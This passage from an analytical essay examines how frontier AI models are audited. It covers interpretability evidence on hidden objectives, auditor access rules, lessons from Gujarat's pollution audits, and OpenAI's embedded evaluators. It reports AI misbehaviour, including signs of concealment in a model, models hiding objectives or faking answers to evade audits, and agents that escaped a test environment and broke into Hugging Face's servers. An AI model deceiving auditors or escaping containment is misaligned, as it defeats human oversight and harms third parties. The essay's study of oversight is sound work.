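Anthropic's risk ratings fit this argument. It published the signs of concealment inside Mythos Preview in April 2026, but raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment only after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the risk at "low rather than very low" and cites those incidents as the reason. However, attacks on real people were also more serious than most of what Anthropic had reported in April, so the type of evidence may not explain the difference.

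Greenblatt still sees uses for internal evidence. It can help researchers find a prompt that makes a model do something obviously wrong, and they can then use that behaviour to convince others. It can also support one interpretation of behaviour over another, which is the kind of evidence needed in the disagreement about newer Claude models. And a company could commit in advance, perhaps in a legally binding contract, to act on a particular internal finding.

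Such a contract would remove the need to persuade anyone at the time, but money would then depend on the reading. The developer would gain from any choice of checkpoint, feature or threshold that kept the reading low, so the contract would have to specify all three before any measurements were made. The other party might search too hard for a bad reading. Greenblatt warns that with enough searching, it might be possible to make any model look misaligned.

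Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once thought that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, reasoning that a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal workings. He now thinks the tools have problems as deep as those of behavioural tests. Models represent many concepts in overlapping patterns, and even the best tools lose some information, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't be sure they haven't missed it. He still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

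The more hidden objectives an audit misses, the less a clean result reduces the chance that a model has one. If one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit detects three quarters of them with no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance from 10% to 2.7%. If the audit detects only a fifth of them, a clean result lowers it to 8.2%. Auditing games can measure the detection rate for planted flaws, but nobody knows the rate for flaws that arise by accident in a frontier model. A developer can lower the detection rate further by quietly narrowing the search, without changing the wording of the verdict.

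A finding about a model's internals can be more useful for raising a safety concern than for clearing the model. Developers would rather have findings that clear the model, because they want to release it.

### The case for white-box access

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. They can also study parts of the model separately and fine-tune it to test whether it still has dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed.

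Much of this would produce behavioural evidence, so Greenblatt's argument doesn't count against it. An auditor might use gradients to find a prompt, then show a regulator only the prompt and the model's answer. The regulator could check the result without understanding the search, so white-box access is worth having even if nobody ever trusts a deception detector.

Developers worry that auditors could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises, or run analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. They also point to legal duties of confidentiality. These measures would make audits slower, and an interface controlled by the developer could restrict which analyses are possible. But auditors in other industries handle valuable secrets under similar arrangements, so the risk of leaks justifies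 safeguards more than it justifies refusing access.

Auditors need more than access to the weights. Casper and colleagues also want them to see information about how the developer built the model, including the training data, the training methods and the developer's own test results. The auditing game supports this, since every successful team relied on the training data. So does AISI's investigation, in which the investigators had the full chain of thought but couldn't establish whether training had caused the bad arguments. Auditors also need time and computing power to build their own tools. If they use the developer's sparse autoencoder, they inherit the developer's choice of which features to label.

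### What the law requires in December 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to hire any, and it gives auditors no right to inspect a model's internals.

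Developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, such as making false statements about catastrophic risk or breaking their own framework. A worrying internal finding isn't itself a violation, but it becomes expensive if the framework promises to delay a release after such a finding. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law. It relies on published frameworks and safety incident reports, and it doesn't require outside audits or access to model internals either.

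The EU goes further. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them and test them against deliberate misuse. The act lets developers do this themselves, but those that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to using independent external evaluators. They are exempt in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include activations and gradients where appropriate. Developers that haven't signed the code can try to meet their legal duties in another way.

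The European Commission has been able to use stronger powers since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. An expert working for the Commission could therefore examine a model's internals over the developer's objections, if the Commission judged this necessary. Other auditors can still examine only what the developer agrees to show them.

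## Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a developer decides who may examine its model, it may not invite back evaluators known for harsh findings. Some of the best evidence on how this pressure affects auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors, then compared the auditors' readings with independent ones (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

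### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator, which could close the factory or have its electricity cut off.

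The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Before the experiment, factories, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Textile factories were the most common kind, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

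To find out how wrong the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at some of these factories, without warning the auditors. For particulates in chimney gases, the auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were just within it (75% to 100% of the limit). The college staff found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were just within it.

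### Taking the choice away from the factory

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to do the work properly. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

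The table compares the two sets of readings for all pollutants near the end of the second year.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 85% | 56% |
| New rules | 67% | 62% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just within the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

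Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

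More honest audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so their experiment can't separate the effects. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. But the changes supported each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. Auditors would also still have needed to please factories to get hired again if they hadn't been randomly assigned. A developer that adopted only one of these changes shouldn't expect the same results.

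### Measuring a model twice

The changes to who chooses and pays the auditor would be the easiest to copy for AI. A regulator could charge frontier developers a levy, pay evaluators a flat fee from it and decide who examines which model. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model than the 34 or more audit firms that took part each year in Gujarat, so assigning them at random would be less useful. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for audits that require this kind of initial work.

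Repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a consistent gap between their readings pointed to false reporting. Some tests of AI models, though, are at least as easy to repeat, because a saved model doesn't change from day to day as a factory's emissions do. If an evaluator reports that a model revealed a password in 30 of 100 runs, and a second team running the same prompts on the same weights gets 5, someone has to explain the difference.

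Interpretability teams have no agreed measuring instrument. One team might report that a model internally recognised 12% of its safety tests as tests, while a second team using a different sparse autoencoder gets 31%. The teams may have chosen different features or thresholds, and neither figure can be treated as correct. Paying the first team for agreeing with the second would encourage both to use the most common method, even if a better one existed. Rerunning the first team's code would expose invented numbers but repeat any bias in the method. An interpretability team also needs the developer's permission to see the activations, whereas anyone with the right instrument can repeat a smokestack reading.

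A check that often misses false reports is a weaker deterrent. Suppose an evaluator would lose $1 million in future work if caught falsifying a report. If a second team checks 20% of reports and recognises every false one, the expected loss from falsifying a report is $200,000. If the team recognises only one in four, the expected loss is $50,000, and the regulator would have to check 80% of reports to get back to $200,000.

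A regulator could instead test evaluators on problems with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Anthropic's auditing game, which used a planted objective, was a similar test. A regulator could have flaws planted in some copies of a model and pay evaluators partly for finding them. This would need the developer's cooperation, and an evaluator who is good at finding planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

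Gujarat's regulator also had a legal limit for each pollutant, but no law sets a maximum level of deception in a model's activations. Even with an accurate reading, an auditor couldn't say whether the model had passed.

### Paying only for faults

In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) use game theory to argue that paying auditors for each fault they find would eventually drive good auditors out of the market.

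In one model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools. AI companies see the decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones in advance, but it can choose how to pay them. Under "adversarial incentives", it pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every auditor and takes the money back from any who let an unsafe company through.

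The problem with the bounty is that companies adapt. When they see that an auditor has good tools, they behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and can't recover the cost of the tools. The auditor then stops investing in tools, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

The table gives an auditor's average profit with the values Bova et al. use in their main example. Good tools cost 1, and the government's payment is 1.2. An auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time with good tools and never without them.

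| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Paid unless they miss something, good tools | Paid unless they miss something, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the auditor has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When companies adapt (the first row), good tools pay off only under vigilant incentives. A larger bounty wouldn't change this. Raising it to 2 would make good tools profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but an auditor facing companies that adapt would still have nobody to catch and lose 1.

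For vigilant incentives to reward good tools in the first row, the payment $g$ must satisfy

$$g>\frac{r_l-r_h}{1-p_l^2}$$

Here $r_h$ and $r_l$ are the auditor's profits before the payment, with and without good tools, and $p_l$ is the chance that an auditor without good tools catches an unsafe company. $p_l$ is squared because an auditor facing two unsafe competitors has to catch both to keep the money. In the example, $g$ must be more than 1. If an auditor without good tools caught half of unsafe companies, $g$ would have to be more than 1.33.

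The last row of the table shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. If companies are always safe, an auditor earns more without tools because there is nothing to miss. In the simulations, auditors sometimes became complacent and unsafe behaviour returned, though much less often than under bounties. Combining the two kinds of payment didn't help, and making bounties even 20% of the total destabilised the system.

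The argument against bounties assumes that companies can tell how good their auditor is. Otherwise, they couldn't relax only when the auditor was weak. Bova et al. also assume that audits are compulsory and that auditors don't collude with companies. Their main model has 50 AI companies, and the incentives worked less well with only 10. That is a concern for frontier AI, which has few leading developers.

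Vigilant incentives also require the government to discover what auditors missed. In Gujarat this took days or weeks, but a hidden flaw in a model might not cause an incident for years. A government could hold back part of the fee for two years, though small nonprofits might struggle to wait that long. The contract would also have to define which problems an evaluator should have found. Claude Mythos 5 did far worse in AISI's later cybersecurity scenarios than its pre-release assessment suggested, but an evaluator hired to test its honesty could reasonably object to losing a fee over that.

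Bova et al. add that bounties give auditors a reason to exaggerate or fake problems. This could be especially dangerous with interpretability findings. Greenblatt warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned. In Gujarat, paying auditors for accuracy avoided this incentive to exaggerate, because an accurate low reading earned as much as an accurate high one.

### Evaluators chosen by OpenAI

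Outside evaluators of frontier models still depend heavily on the developers. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access after Anthropic had promised to do so, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, under which assessors should give the company time to fix problems before they publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

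On November 16, OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with those of the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, new rules | Transluce at OpenAI |
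|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | OpenAI pays no fee, but covers computing and workspace |
| Who repeats the measurements | Usually nobody | Engineering colleges | The published terms don't provide for it |

Transluce avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing a fee, but it still needs OpenAI's permission to do its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and the two plan a larger assessment in 2027, after the pilot, but haven't settled the details. An evaluator that wants to be invited back faces some of the same pressure as an auditor that wants to be rehired. The other three evaluators may have different payment terms.

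Transluce has editorial control over its report and will say which requests OpenAI turned down. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers can see unfavorable results. The committee can also hear complaints about access.

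Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the pilot's publication terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

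Goodfire's role is the closest to the audits of model internals discussed earlier. Its interpretability researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Unlike Sureel, then, Goodfire hasn't agreed to be sold to a company with a stake in its measurements. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a team that helps a developer fix a model shouldn't also certify it.

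Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees with the criticism but welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible.

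### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators also depend on employees, who know which tests the company ran and which results worried people. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can talk.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

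Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't said exactly what they did wrong, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even leaks to an evaluator it invited.

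The dismissals could make audits worse even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know where Korbak went wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators very little. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Written rules on what staff may share would help. Anthropic's agreement to let employees give METR confidential information is one example.

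Apollo Research's terms give OpenAI some control over how Apollo uses what employees tell it. Apollo can't publish what staff say in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, but it makes a worried employee's account hard to use when no document supports it.

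### Proposals for independent bodies

Hadfield and Clark's proposal for "regulatory markets" would give governments more control over auditors while leaving the audits to private firms. As Bova et al. describe it, governments would license private regulators and set the targets that the regulators' clients must meet. AI companies would have to buy services from a licensed regulator, which could lose its licence if its clients missed the targets.

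Gujarat's experience suggests that licences aren't enough. Its auditors needed certificates that the regulator could withdraw, but factories chose and paid the auditors, and many reports were false. A regulatory market would have the same weakness unless the government checked the private regulators' work or assigned them to companies. Bova et al. also think the government would need to monitor AI companies itself.

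Since 2002 a nonprofit corporation has supervised the auditors of American public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate AI models, which will be an important exception if it uses this power.

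Evaluators can improve their working conditions without a new law. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every credible evaluator refused to work below an agreed minimum of access and freedom to publish, a developer couldn't get easier terms by choosing a different evaluator. But a single respected evaluator willing to accept less would weaken the others' position.
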